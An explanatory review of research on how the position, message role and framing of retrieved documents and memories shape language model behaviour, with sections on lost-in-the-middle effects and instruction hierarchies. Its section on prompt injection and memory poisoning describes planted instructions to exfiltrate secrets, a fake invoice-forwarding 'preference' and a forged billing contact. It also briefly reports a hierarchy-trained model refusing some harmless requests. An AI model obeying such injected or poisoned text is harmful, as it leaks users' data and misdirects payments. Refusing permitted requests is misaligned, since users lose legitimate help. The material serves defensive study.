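# How the placement and framing of retrieved context changes what language models do and trust

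## What does a model see when a document or a memory is retrieved for it?

Retrieved context is text that software fetches and adds to a language model's input, such as a web page, a company file, the output of a program, or a note saved from an earlier conversation. Without it, a model has only what it learned in training and the rest of its input, so nearly every product built on one retrieves some text. For example, a customer-service bot looks up an order before it answers, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini save facts about their users and retrieve them in later conversations.

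Developers often choose where to put retrieved text in the input and how to frame it for reasons that have little to do with how the model will treat it. The same sentence can look like a rule from the company that runs the product, a search result, or a note the model wrote earlier.

### One stream of tokens

A model reads tokens (words or pieces of words) in a single sequence. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) point out in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that this same sequence contains the standing instructions, the user's questions, the earlier replies, the fetched pages and the model's own reasoning.

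Role tags are special tokens that divide the stream by marking where each message starts and which role it belongs to. The system role holds instructions from the operator, the company or developer behind the application. The user role holds what the person types, the assistant role holds what the model produced, and the tool role holds what other programs sent back.

OpenAI (2025) published the complete format for its gpt-oss models, so anyone can look at such a stream. Each message consists of an opening marker, a header with the role, a second marker, the content and a closing marker. Like other tokens, the markers have numbers in the model's vocabulary, with 200006 opening a message and 200007 closing it. In an example from OpenAI's guide, someone asks about the weather in San Francisco. By the last step, the input is a single string that contains, in order, the date and some settings,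 the developer's instructions with a list of available functions, the question, the model's reasoning that it needs a weather function, its call to that function, the result (sunny, 20 degrees), and the opening of a new assistant message, which the model continues.

The tags also encode a ranking, which models learn in training and follow imperfectly. OpenAI's order, from highest to lowest, is system, developer, user, assistant, tool. But a tag only records which slot the software put the text in. If a developer pastes a stranger's email into the system prompt, the email is tagged as the operator's words.

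### How a document gets into the stream

Retrieving a document takes three steps: query, search and insertion. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to use a browser tool that follows these steps. The model writes a call to a search function, with a query and, optionally, the number of results to return (ten by default). Generation then stops while ordinary software runs the search, puts the results in a new message whose role is the tool's name, and appends that message to the context. The software then restarts the model on the full context, including its earlier reasoning. The model can now open a result at a given line, look for an exact phrase on the page, or answer.

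The source label in this arrangement is also just text. The tool prints a number in brackets before each page it displays, and its description in the system message includes an instruction to cite by that number and by line.

In many applications, software compares the user's latest message with an index of stored passages and pastes the closest matches into the prompt before the model runs. The comparison is usually a semantic search, which ranks passages by similarity of meaning, so a match need not share words with the message. Because the model made no tool call, the developer has to put the passages somewhere other than a tool result.

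### How a memory gets into the stream

A memory takes a longer route: write, consolidation, storage, retrieval, insertion. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for attacks on the memory of agents (models that act by calling tools), write the route as a loop over sessions. The memory store, a database that keeps text between sessions, starts empty, so M₀ = ∅. Before session t, a retrieval function ρ searches the store as the previous session left it, with the user's request x as the query:

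c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

Software joins the result c_t to the request, and the agent does its work. The session leaves a record τ_t, made up of the request, the agent's actions, everything its tools returned and the final reply. An update function U then folds that record into the store:

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

Products differ mostly in U, which covers consolidation, the step in which a model rewrites a conversation or document into short stored memories. Of the five systems that Yang and colleagues compare, Mem0 extracts separate facts, A-MEM keeps notes with links between them, Graphiti builds a graph of entities and their relations, Letta uses a hierarchy of stores, and Memora links general knowledge to records of particular episodes.

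Systems also differ in when they save memories. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of how stored memories distort replies, gives ChatGPT as an example of a system that extracts memories at each turn and Claude as one that does so at the end of a session. In Nous Research's Hermes Agent, the model has to save a memory itself by calling a memory tool. Nous Research's *Persistent Memory* warns that small models often confirm a save without making the call. The store for the agent's notes holds 2,200 characters. When a new entry would overflow it, the tool returns an error and the agent must shorten or delete old entries, so it rewrites some memories a second time, long after the conversation they came from.

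Some memory systems search for relevant memories, while others put every memory in the prompt. Zep, a company that sells memory for agents, uses the four most recent messages as its query and combines semantic, full-text and graph search (*Retrieving context*). Zep returns a block of text with a summary of the user and a list of facts, each with the dates between which it was true. Because Zep can take a few minutes to process new messages, the application also sends the last four to six messages in raw form. Pulipaka and colleagues describe a simpler design, which they say many deployed assistants use, where the prompt is the whole set of memories followed by the query, p = [M_u ∥ q].

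Suppose an agent handles a small firm's invoices. In March it reads an email in which J. Ortiz says that Dana Reyes now deals with billing at Acme. The email enters the stream as a tool result. When the session ends, consolidation turns it into a line for the store, "Acme's billing contact is Dana Reyes." In June the user asks the agent to send Acme its invoice, a search finds the line, and software inserts it into the context. The email is no longer there. Unless the software saved the source along with the claim, the line is a source-stripped memory, which keeps the claim but not who made it.

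### Prompt injection and memory poisoning

Anything an agent retrieves could carry an attack. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it came from someone entitled to give it instructions. Ye and colleagues use the example of a web page with a hidden instruction to send a file of secrets to an outside address. The page arrives as tool output, which the model should treat only as information, but the attack works if the model follows the hidden instruction.

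Memory poisoning is prompt injection or false information that enters a memory store and takes effect in a later session. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that presents an attacker's wish as the user's own preference to forward outgoing invoices to a certain address. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, while an agent with memory may store the "preference" and apply it to every invoice from then on. In their threat model, the attacker needs only to make one addition to one tool result, without controlling the system prompt, the user's requests or the memory software.

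The delay can be even longer. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) describes a hypothetical case, based on patterns from real research, in which an assistant processes a shared document containing hidden instructions but doesn't act on them. Days later, a message in an unrelated conversation triggers the instructions, and the assistant writes the attacker's text into its memory. From then on, the attacker receives every update to the user's schedule.

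Poisoning can work without a command. If Dana Reyes forged the email from J. Ortiz, then the statement "Acme's billing contact is Dana Reyes" is the entire attack, and a filter that looks for instructions will find none. Only the statement's origin might reveal the attack, so Microsoft advises developers to establish the user's intent and the origin of a memory before storing it.

### Position, channel and framing

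A retrieved passage can vary in position, channel and framing while its content stays the same. Position is whether the passage comes early, in the middle or late in the sequence of tokens. Channel is the message role that carries it. Framing is how the passage is presented, including its wording, stated certainty, voice and any source it cites. Framing also includes any provenance label, which gives the passage's origin and how far it can be relied on.

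The Acme sentence can arrive in at least five packages:

| Package | What the model reads | Channel | Usual position |
|---|---|---|---|
| System line | `Acme's billing contact is Dana Reyes.` | System | Front, among the operator's instructions |
| Inline user text | `Acme's billing contact is Dana Reyes. Please send the June invoice.` | User | End, in the latest request |
| Tool result | `{"source": "email from J. Ortiz, 3 March 2026", "text": "Acme's billing contact is Dana Reyes."}` | Tool | Right after the call that fetched it |
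| Labelled memory | `Memory entry (source: email from J. Ortiz, 3 March 2026; not confirmed): Acme's billing contact is Dana Reyes.` | System or user, depending on the software | Front or end |
| Note to self | `I remember that Acme's billing contact is Dana Reyes.` | System or user, depending on the software | Front or end |

The last two closely resemble formats used in real software. Letta puts memories in named blocks, each with a description of its purpose and a character count, according to Letta's *Memory blocks (core memory)*. The standard fields do not include a source, so the labelled entry in the table is better documented than Letta's default. Hermes Agent puts its entries under the heading "MEMORY (your personal notes)", followed by bare statements such as the user's preference for short answers. That heading presents the entries as the agent's own and omits who first made each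 claim.

Moving a sentence from the user's message to the system prompt changes both its channel and its position, because the system prompt normally comes first. If the model then relies on the sentence more, or less, an experimenter cannot tell which change was responsible. Comparing the system prompt with a tool result also changes the framing, since tool results, unlike operators' instructions, tend to come with a source field.

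Framing, position and channel can be tested separately. A researcher can vary only the framing by putting the labelled memory and the note to self in the same slot, or only the position by moving a user message from the start of the conversation to the end. Isolating the channel used to be harder, but Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* documents a feature of Claude Opus 4.8 that lets a developer add a system message late in a conversation, which can then be compared with a user message containing the same words at the same point. OpenAI has also weakened the link between channel and position. Starting with GPT-6.2, it appends a request's top-level instructions after the rest of the input, so a developer who uses that field can no longer assume that the text comes first.

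Ye and colleagues found that a passage's position, or a plain statement that "the following is user text", can shift which role a model internally assigns to the passage. Even in a clean design that keeps the actual channel fixed, the experimenter can therefore change which channel the model takes the passage to come from.

### Where memory software puts memories

Developers put memories in different parts of the context. Pulipaka and colleagues report that the large consumer assistants usually add them at the start of a conversation. This finding is based partly on system prompts that people have extracted from the products. Hermes Agent also uses the system prompt, and Letta puts its memory blocks at the start of the agent's prompt. Google Cloud's *Memory Bank quickstart with ADK* (its kit for building agents) describes two tools, one that adds memories to the system instruction at every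 turn and one that retrieves them only when the model calls it. The LlamaIndex framework has a setting that lets developers choose between the system message and the latest user message. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, delivers the user's file of project instructions as a user message directly after the system prompt.

Vectorize's guide *Control Recall Injection in OpenClaw with Hindsight* describes a memory plugin with a setting that places memories before the system prompt, after it, or in a user message. Vectorize recommends the default, before the system prompt, for the "strongest memory framing", but the guide contains no measurements to support that.

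Cost explains part of the variety. As a model reads its input, it computes an intermediate state for every token. Providers save these states so that a later request with the same beginning can reuse them, up to the first token that differs. This is called prompt caching. Anthropic's cached prefix contains the tool definitions, then the system prompt, then the messages, according to its *Prompt caching*. On most OpenAI models since GPT-5.6, storing a prefix for the default half hour costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and each reuse costs a tenth of the normal price. Ten requests over the same prefix therefore cost 1.25 + 9 × 0.1 = 2.15 times the price of reading it once, compared with 10 times without caching.

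A memory block that changes at every turn spoils this if it sits in the system prompt, because the model has to reprocess the whole conversation that follows it. One solution is to freeze the block. Hermes Agent loads its memories once, when a session starts, and anything it saves during the session appears in the system prompt only in the next session. The other solution is to put the block near the end of the prompt.

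Zep's *Agent memory placement can cut your token bill up to 2x* tests the second option. The company replayed one scripted conversation twice on Claude Opus 4.8, with about 12,000 tokens of fixed instructions and tool definitions, once with the memory block in the system prompt and once with it in a final message. Putting the block in the system prompt cost 1.3 times as much at 18 turns, 1.6 times as much at 36 and 1.9 times as much at 54. This is a vendor's test of a single script, though the mechanism makes a saving unsurprising. The test cannot show whether the move changes what a model does with the memories, because Zep kept the model's replies identical in both runs.

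Zep has changed its advice on where to put the retrieved block. An older guide, Zep's *Using Memory*, put it in the system prompt. The article on costs recommended a fake tool message at the end (a tool result for a call the model never made) or, on Claude Opus 4.8, a late system message. Zep's current *Memory security best practices* tells developers to treat every retrieved block as untrusted data, to keep it out of system and developer messages, and not to invent tool results. Anthropic similarly warns that a retrieved document placed in a late system message gains the operator's authority.

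For OpenAI's models, Zep now places the prefetched block in a user-level message, after the conversation history and just before the latest request. This late position still preserves the cache, but the message has less authority than the channel Zep used before. For Anthropic's models, Zep prefers a real tool call whenever the block may contain other people's text. The exception is applications such as voice agents, where the extra round trip takes too long. For those, Zep uses a user message, which it describes as the weaker placement.

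## Does the position of a passage in a long context still change whether it is used?

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that language models often failed to use a fact in the middle of a long input but used it when it came first or last. The effect, now known by the paper's title, combines primacy (better use of text near the start) and recency (better use of text near the end). In recent large models, the effect is small when the task is to look up a single fact, but larger when the surrounding text suggests other answers.

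### The curve of 2023

Liu and colleagues took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each answered by a paragraph of Wikipedia. For each question, they built prompts with 10, 20 or 30 short passages, only one of which contained the answer. The others were distractors, the Wikipedia passages that a search system ranked most relevant among those without the answer. The team then changed the position of the answer passage, kept the rest the same, and counted a reply as correct if it contained an accepted answer.

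"Lost in the Middle" tested GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-1.3, each also in a longer-context version, and two open models, MPT-30B-Instruct and LongChat-13B. With 20 passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8% of the questions correctly when the passage containing the answer came first, 57.2%, 53.8% and 55.4% when it came fifth, tenth and fifteenth, and 63.2% when it came last, which forms a U-shaped curve. With no passages, the model scored 56.1%, slightly better than when the answer was in the tenth or fifteenth passage. Claude-1.3's scores varied much less, from 55.9% to 60.1%, so even in 2023 the size of the effect depended heavily on the model.

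The U-shaped pattern remained when the distractors were random Wikipedia passages, when the team shuffled the distractors and told the model so, and when they tested MPT-30B without its instruction training. GPT-4, tested on a sample of 500 questions, scored higher than the other models but showed the same pattern. In the Llama 2 family, the 13B and 70B models showed the full U, but the 7B model showed only a bias toward the end of the context.

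*HELMET* (2024), a benchmark for long-context models, found a different pattern on longer inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Models mostly favoured text near the end of the input, and when the input was long they often did better with a fact in the middle than with one at the start.

### Newer models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the 2023 design with eight newer models. They again used 20 documents per question and put the answer at positions 0, 4, 9, 14 and 19, counting from zero. The questions came from MLQA, a multilingual dataset, with 500 in each of four languages, so every model answered 2,500 prompts per language. The score e at each position is the share of answers that match exactly, and the measure of bias is the gap between the best and the worst position:

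Δ = max e − min e

With thinking mode off (no long reasoning before the answer), the gaps in percentage points were:

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
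| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's gap in 2023 was 22 points, about ten times GPT-5.2's gap in English. The remaining gaps are partly noise. Because Δ is the best of five scores minus the worst, chance alone pushes it above zero, and 2.1 points is only ten or eleven questions out of 500. Still, Li and colleagues see a distinct U in most models' curves, which chance would not produce so regularly. The two DeepSeek models' curves were flatter with thinking turned on.

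The comparison with 2023 somewhat favors the new models, because Li and colleagues drew their distractors at random from the dataset, whereas the original ones closely matched the question. Liu and colleagues had found that random distractors make the test easier, so the 2026 results are a weaker guide to how models handle a search that returns 20 similar passages.

*Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (McKinnon, 2025) found that position had no effect in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. McKinnon inserted 20 invented exchanges at even intervals into the script of the television series *Friends*. In one, Monica tells Phoebe that her favourite ice cream is honey lavender. McKinnon then asked the model 26 questions about these exchanges at once, with thinking off. It answered all of them correctly at each of seven lengths, the longest of which filled 92% of its context window of about a million tokens.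 But the script contained no competing or conflicting facts that could be mistaken for the answers.

Two small tests did find a clear effect. In *BERAG* (2026), which deals with questions about images, Qwen3-VL did better than its predecessor but still strongly favoured the right document when it was among the first four of 20. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reran a version of the 2023 test on a single model with 40 questions. Moving the answer passage changed accuracy more than raising the number of documents from 10 to 30 did.

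Much larger drops appear when the task itself sits in the middle of the prompt. The tests above move only the evidence. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school mathematics problem either at the end of a long prompt or halfway through it. The filler around it was ordinary prose, other problems with worked solutions, or other problems without them.

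When a math problem was placed in 8,000 tokens of ordinary prose, its position changed the first five models' scores by at most 4 points. When the surrounding text was instead other unsolved problems of the same total length, DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 100% with the target problem at the end to 68% with it in the middle, and MiMo-V2.5-Pro fell from 100% to 44%. Repeating the target problem at the end brought all nine models back to within 4 points of their end-position scores. For the first five models, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle position matched the correct answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22% in the end position. The models could apparently do the mathematics but often solved the wrong problem.

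Each condition had only 50 problems, so the margin of error is up to 14 points, but several of the drops are far larger. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that interference from question-like text may describe their result better than position does. Either way, the result matters for agents, because a task the user states early in a session is soon followed by a long series of tool results, some of which may contain other people's requests.

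### Distracting passages

A search over real documents often returns several passages that look right, some of which are misleading. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) studied how position changes the effect of these misleading passages.

To measure how misleading a passage is, they showed a model a question q with one passage p that lacks the answer, and told it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not help. The distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

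DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

They called a passage a hard distractor if this value was above 0.8 and a weak one if it was below 0.2.

They first tested position in a controlled setting with five passages. With the right passage among weak distractors, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 80.8% when it was in the first slot, 79.0% in the second and 82.7% in the last, a shallow U. They then moved a hard distractor through the slots instead. Its distracting effect was 36–44% near the start or end of the list and 28–34% in the middle. The positions that make the right passage more useful therefore also make a misleading one more distracting. Adding a single hard distractor lowered the model's score by 5 to 8 points, more than the 3.7-point gap between the best and worst slots for the right passage.

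In realistic retrieval, these effects largely cancelled out. For more than 60% of the questions, the top ten passages from the better search systems included at least one hard distractor, and the systems that found more right passages also found more misleading ones. Cuconasu and colleagues compared five ways of ordering the top five passages, including one that put the highest-ranked passages in the positions the model favours. With that order and a random order, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 71.7% and 71.0% respectively, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 74.3% and 74.6%. None of the orders differed significantly from a random one.

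These were factual questions with few passages, and the largest model had 70 billion parameters, so the cancellation may not hold for longer contexts or other tasks. Position can also do harm in a particular case even if its average effect is near zero. Suppose a memory store returns a line naming Dana Reyes as Acme's billing contact and an older line naming someone else. The model is more likely to use whichever line is in the better position, and software that doesn't know which line is correct can't choose the order that helps.

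Models might also treat order as a sign of quality, since search results usually list the best first. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) estimated how much each document contributed to an answer. The first documents contributed more when the prompt presented the documents as a ranking, but contributions were even across positions when the experimenters shuffled them. The prompts were short, and a good ranking puts better documents first, so the first documents may have contributed more because of their content rather than their position.

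### Proposed causes

A language model processes its input in layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every token take in information from other tokens, weighting some more heavily than others. Causal masking limits each token to information from itself and the tokens before it. This favours early text, because the earlier a token appears, the more tokens it can influence. The advantage compounds across layers, because tokens in the middle pass on information from the start to later tokens, which pass it on again.

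Other parts of the design favour late text. The model makes its prediction at the last token, and each layer adds its result to a token's existing state instead of replacing it. This residual connection preserves much of what the last tokens already held. Many models also use a positional encoding that favours nearby tokens. ALiBi, for example, lowers the attention score between two tokens in proportion to the distance between them.

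Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, combine these forces in one formula. For layer t,

R_t = (1 − λ_t) I + λ_t A_t

Here A_t is a table of attention weights, in which row i shows how much token i takes from each token it can see. I is the identity matrix, which leaves every token as it was, and λ_t is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of attention relative to the residual connection. Multiplying the layers gives

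P = R_T ⋯ R_2 R_1

and the last row of P estimates how much each input token influences the next word.

A case with three tokens is small enough to work by hand. Let each token spread its attention evenly over everything it can see, so that the rows of A are (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). With λ = 1/2, the last row of R is (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). Repeated multiplication gives these shares of influence for the first, middle and last token, rounded to whole percentages:

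| Layers | With residual connection (λ = 1/2) | Attention only (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17, 17, 67 | 33, 33, 33 |
| 2 | 32, 24, 44 | 61, 28, 11 |
| 3 | 45, 25, 30 | 79, 18, 4 |

With the residual connection, the middle token has the least influence after two layers, even though the calculation doesn't use its content. With attention alone, influence shifts towards the first token. A fourth layer at λ = 1/2 would remove the U shape in the residual case too (56, 24, 20), so the shape depends on how λ varies with depth. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that, under certain bounds on the weights, all influence ends up on the first token if the λ values add up to infinity as layers are added, while later tokens keep some influence if the sum is finite.

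Herasimchyk and colleagues then estimated λ for each layer of real models and compared the predicted influence of each token with how strongly small changes to it affected the model's output. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the average distance between predicted and measured influence was 0.09, where zero is a perfect match, compared with 0.62 for a theory that includes only attention. Most of these tests used inputs of 256 tokens, and they leave open whether the influence curve explains failures to answer questions.

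If the cause is structural, the bias should not depend on what the text means. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, confirmed this in four older models with windows of ten words. Scrambling the words hardly changed the importance of each position (the correlation was above 0.99). The bias towards recent words grew from layer to layer, while the bias towards the first words peaked in the early layers. This seems to contradict the drift towards the start in the table, but the measurements differ. Rahimi and colleagues measured where the important information sits at each layer, and by the last layers much of the information from early words has probably moved into the state of the last word.

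*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the U exists in a model with random weights, before any training. In its measurements of the first 100 training steps, the dip in the middle deepened relative to the end.

Attention sinks are another possible cause of primacy. A sink is a token, usually the first, that draws a large share of the attention from later tokens although it carries little meaning. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, traced the sink at the first position to a circuit spanning two blocks of the model. The circuit arises from the structure of causal attention and needs no meaningful content. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) found three interacting components behind the sink in GPT-2. Other models have sinks without one or another of these components, so no single mechanism explains them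 all. A sink also doesn't directly explain why a model would make better use of the first document, since the first token of a chat is typically just a marker.

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, connect attention sinks to what a model has to retrieve during training. They trained small models from scratch on lists of 64 items. Models that had to recall the whole list tended to start with the first items, a form of primacy. Models that had to recall only the last one to seven items showed recency. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks showed the U-shaped pattern. A one-billion-parameter Llama model given the same combined training recalled almost everything, although it started its recall from both ends of the list.

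The mask seems necessary for primacy as well. T5, whose encoder reads in both directions, learned to recall the whole list without favouring the start. When Salvatore and colleagues disrupted the layers that contained sinks, primacy disappeared and recall of the last few items hardly changed. However, the disruption also lowered the GPT-2 models' recall across the rest of the list.

These accounts imply different things about new models. If architecture fixed the curve, a model with a causal mask and residual connections would keep it regardless of its training. If the demands of training matter, training a model to retrieve facts from anywhere in a long text should reduce the drop in performance in the middle. The sink account predicts only that weakening sinks will weaken primacy but not recency.

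Herasimchyk and colleagues measured a U-shaped influence curve in the base version of Qwen3-8B, yet Li and colleagues, who tested a different version, found a gap of only 3.5 points between positions in English. The tests also used different input lengths, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model can have a built-in positional bias and still answer well from passages in the middle. An older result also suggests that training matters. Liu and colleagues found that the performance of Flan-UL2, which like T5 has an encoder that reads in both directions, varied by only 1.9 points with position when inputs were no longer than those in its training. On longer inputs, its performance followed a U-shaped curve, which causal masking alone cannot explain.

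### Finding a passage and trusting it

A model that ignores a passage may have failed to find it, or may have found it but relied on another passage or on what it learned in training. Better placement might help an agent that overlooks the note about Dana Reyes, but an agent needs some reason to trust the note if it has already read and discounted it.

One test by Liu and colleagues measured only whether models could find information. They gave models a list of up to 300 pairs of random identifiers and asked for the partner of one of them, so the models didn't have to judge whether anything was true. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect, while the long-context version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% accuracy in the worst case. Putting the question before the list as well as after it raised that model's accuracy to 100%. The same change barely affected how accuracy varied with position for Wikipedia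 passages, so the difficulty there involved more than matching a string. McKinnon's test with the *Friends* script also measures whether models can find information.

The tests with 20 documents require a model both to find the relevant passages and to choose among them. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking than without. In 38% of them, the model without thinking had failed to reconcile conflicting documents, and in 28% it had cited documents but left out the most relevant one. The remaining 34% had no clear explanation. So at least some of the errors came from choosing poorly among passages that the model had read.

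Position can also affect a model's choice when it doesn't have to search for the answer. In a separate multiple-choice test, Li and colleagues moved the correct answer between options A and D. With a prompt to reason step by step, GPT-5.2's score varied by 3.6 points in English but by 20.8 in Chinese. This may reflect a preference for certain letters as much as for certain positions, since the correct answer's letter changed whenever its position did.

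*RAG-Stress* (2026) comes closest to measuring reliance on evidence itself. One of its checks varies the position of words separately from the order of whole documents. Under a strict instruction, measured reliance was 10.9 points higher at the end than in the middle in one setting and 9.6 points higher in the other. Under a softer instruction, the differences were 5.0 and 6.6 points, too small to distinguish from zero with about 200 questions each. The check did not show that the instruction changes the effect of position.

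None of these experiments shows that a model believes a passage more because of its position. An experimenter could test this by asking the model to quote the passage before answering, then comparing positions only in the cases where the quotation is correct. Any remaining difference would be hard to attribute to a failure to find the text, but it could still have more than one cause, because position is also a cue to who is speaking.

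## Does the same text weigh more in the system prompt than inline or in a tool result?

Models are trained to give the most weight to instructions in the system prompt and the least to those in tool results. This ranking doesn't cover statements of fact, such as "Acme's billing contact is Dana Reyes." The few experiments that moved a false statement between channels found no consistent order.

### The intended ranking

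Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the ranking in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) as a defence against prompt injection and similar attacks. Models of the time often gave a command in an email or web page the same priority as the developer's instructions. Wallace and colleagues compared this to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. OpenAI still uses their order, which places the model's own outputs above tool outputs, but has since added the developer level.

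A model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. If the system prompt sets up a car salesman bot and the user asks it to speak Spanish, the bot should do so. If the user tells it to sell a car for one dollar, it should ignore the instruction or refuse.

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on both compatible and conflicting instructions. To create compatible ones, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed them at different levels. They trained the model to respond as if it had received the whole request at once. When instructions conflicted, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. They treated every instruction in a web page or other tool result as conflicting, and used a second model, rewarded for confusing the first, to write injections for search results.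 The trained model resisted attacks much better, including some kinds it hadn't been trained on, but it also ignored or refused some harmless requests.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the current rule in terms of acceptable responses. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses and Cᵢ the set that satisfies the instructions of role i, counting down from the system role. Then

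Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they do not.

Suppose the system prompt forbids revealing a PIN, the user asks for an answer in French, and a web page contains an instruction to reveal the PIN. The model can satisfy both the system prompt and the user by answering in French without the PIN. It can't also follow the web page's instruction, so it ignores that instruction.

Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini on this rule. An attacking model wrote the lower-ranked message, and a short program checked whether the reply still obeyed the higher-ranked one. Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Robustness against people who adapted their attacks to the model rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The score for conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86%, and the model did slightly worse in a comparison of ordinary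 chat replies.

### Tool outputs, memories and plain facts

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions in a "chain of command". Every instruction has an authority level, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, gives the order as platform, developer, user and guideline, with untrusted data ignored by default. Within a level, explicit instructions take precedence over implicit ones, and position is the next tie-breaker, with later instructions taking precedence over earlier ones.

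Guo and colleagues' version of the ranking treats tool messages as untrusted. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) applies the same idea to several providers' message formats. It places files, command output and structured results from tools at the tool level, even if the provider's format carries them inside a user message, as Anthropic's does.

None of these rankings has a level for stored memories. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) puts conversation history between the user and tools, but a memory from last March is no longer part of that history. In practice, a memory gets the rank of whichever message the software puts it in. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) criticises this reliance on a few fixed roles, because every instruction in the same type of message gets equal privilege. If memory software puts the Acme line in the system prompt, the line rises from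 the tool level to the operator's rank without any check.

The effect of that rank on facts is less clear. In Guo and colleagues' formula, a plain statement rules out no response, so a higher-ranked instruction can't override it. Wallace and colleagues give the example of a search for a basketball score, in which one result contains a command to email the user's conversation to an attacker and another gives the score as 121–105. The model should ignore the command and report the score. A model trained this way learns to use facts from the lowest-ranked channel, so the fact that it resists commands in tool results doesn't mean it will resist false scores.

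Whether text works as an instruction or a fact also depends on the context. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* gives the example of an email that contains no instruction in one conversation but, in another, implies a request to share project details that the system prompt protects. Similarly, the Acme line is only information until the user asks the agent to send an invoice, and then it determines where the invoice goes.

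### Tests with conflicting instructions

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether models obey the system prompt when a user contradicts it on something trivial. They combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible rules, such as "at least 10 sentences" and "less than 5 sentences". One rule went into the system message and the other into the user message with the task. They also tested each pair with the rules swapped, for 1,200 prompts in total, and repeated the test with longer, more realistic wording.

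The six models, all from 2024, followed a single rule 75–91% of the time when nothing contradicted it. When the rules conflicted, they followed only the system's rule in 9.6–45.8% of replies on average. Some of the remaining replies satisfied neither rule. The models also had preferences unrelated, for the most part, to rank. All of them favoured lowercase over capitals and more than ten sentences over fewer than five.

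In another test, Geng and colleagues labelled the two rules and added a sentence stating which one the model should follow in a conflict. They put this sentence in either the system message or the user message, which comes close to moving the same text between roles. The table shows the percentage of replies that followed only the rule with priority.

| Model | No added sentence or labels | Sentence in system message | Sentence in user message |
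|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.1 | 38.7 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8 | 37.2 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.2 | 75.8 | 79.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.3 | 76.8 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.7 | 70.5 | 80.7 |
| GPT-4o | 47.0 | 71.4 | 75.1 |

The sentence worked at least as well in the user message as in the system message for all six models, although the ranking gives the user message less authority. But the user message also comes later and contains the task, so its position may have made up for its lower rank. The main test has the same problem, because the system's rule always came first and the user's rule was always next to the task.

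Newer models do much better. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflict scenarios, running each scenario five times. In some, the user asks for something the system prompt forbids, such as a banned word. In others, the user gives an ordinary task, such as summarising emails, and a tool result contains an instruction to do something else. On average, models followed the system prompt over the user in 84.6% of cases, and the user over the tool result in 69.6%.

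Those averages hide large differences:

| Model | System over user (%) | User over tool (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3 | 97.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 100.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7 | 61.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1 | 33.7 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4 | 5.4 |
| Mean of 32 configurations | 84.6 | 69.6 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4 already have successors, so this benchmark is close to solved for the best models. Grok 4.20's scores show that a model can learn to follow the system prompt without learning to ignore instructions in tool results.

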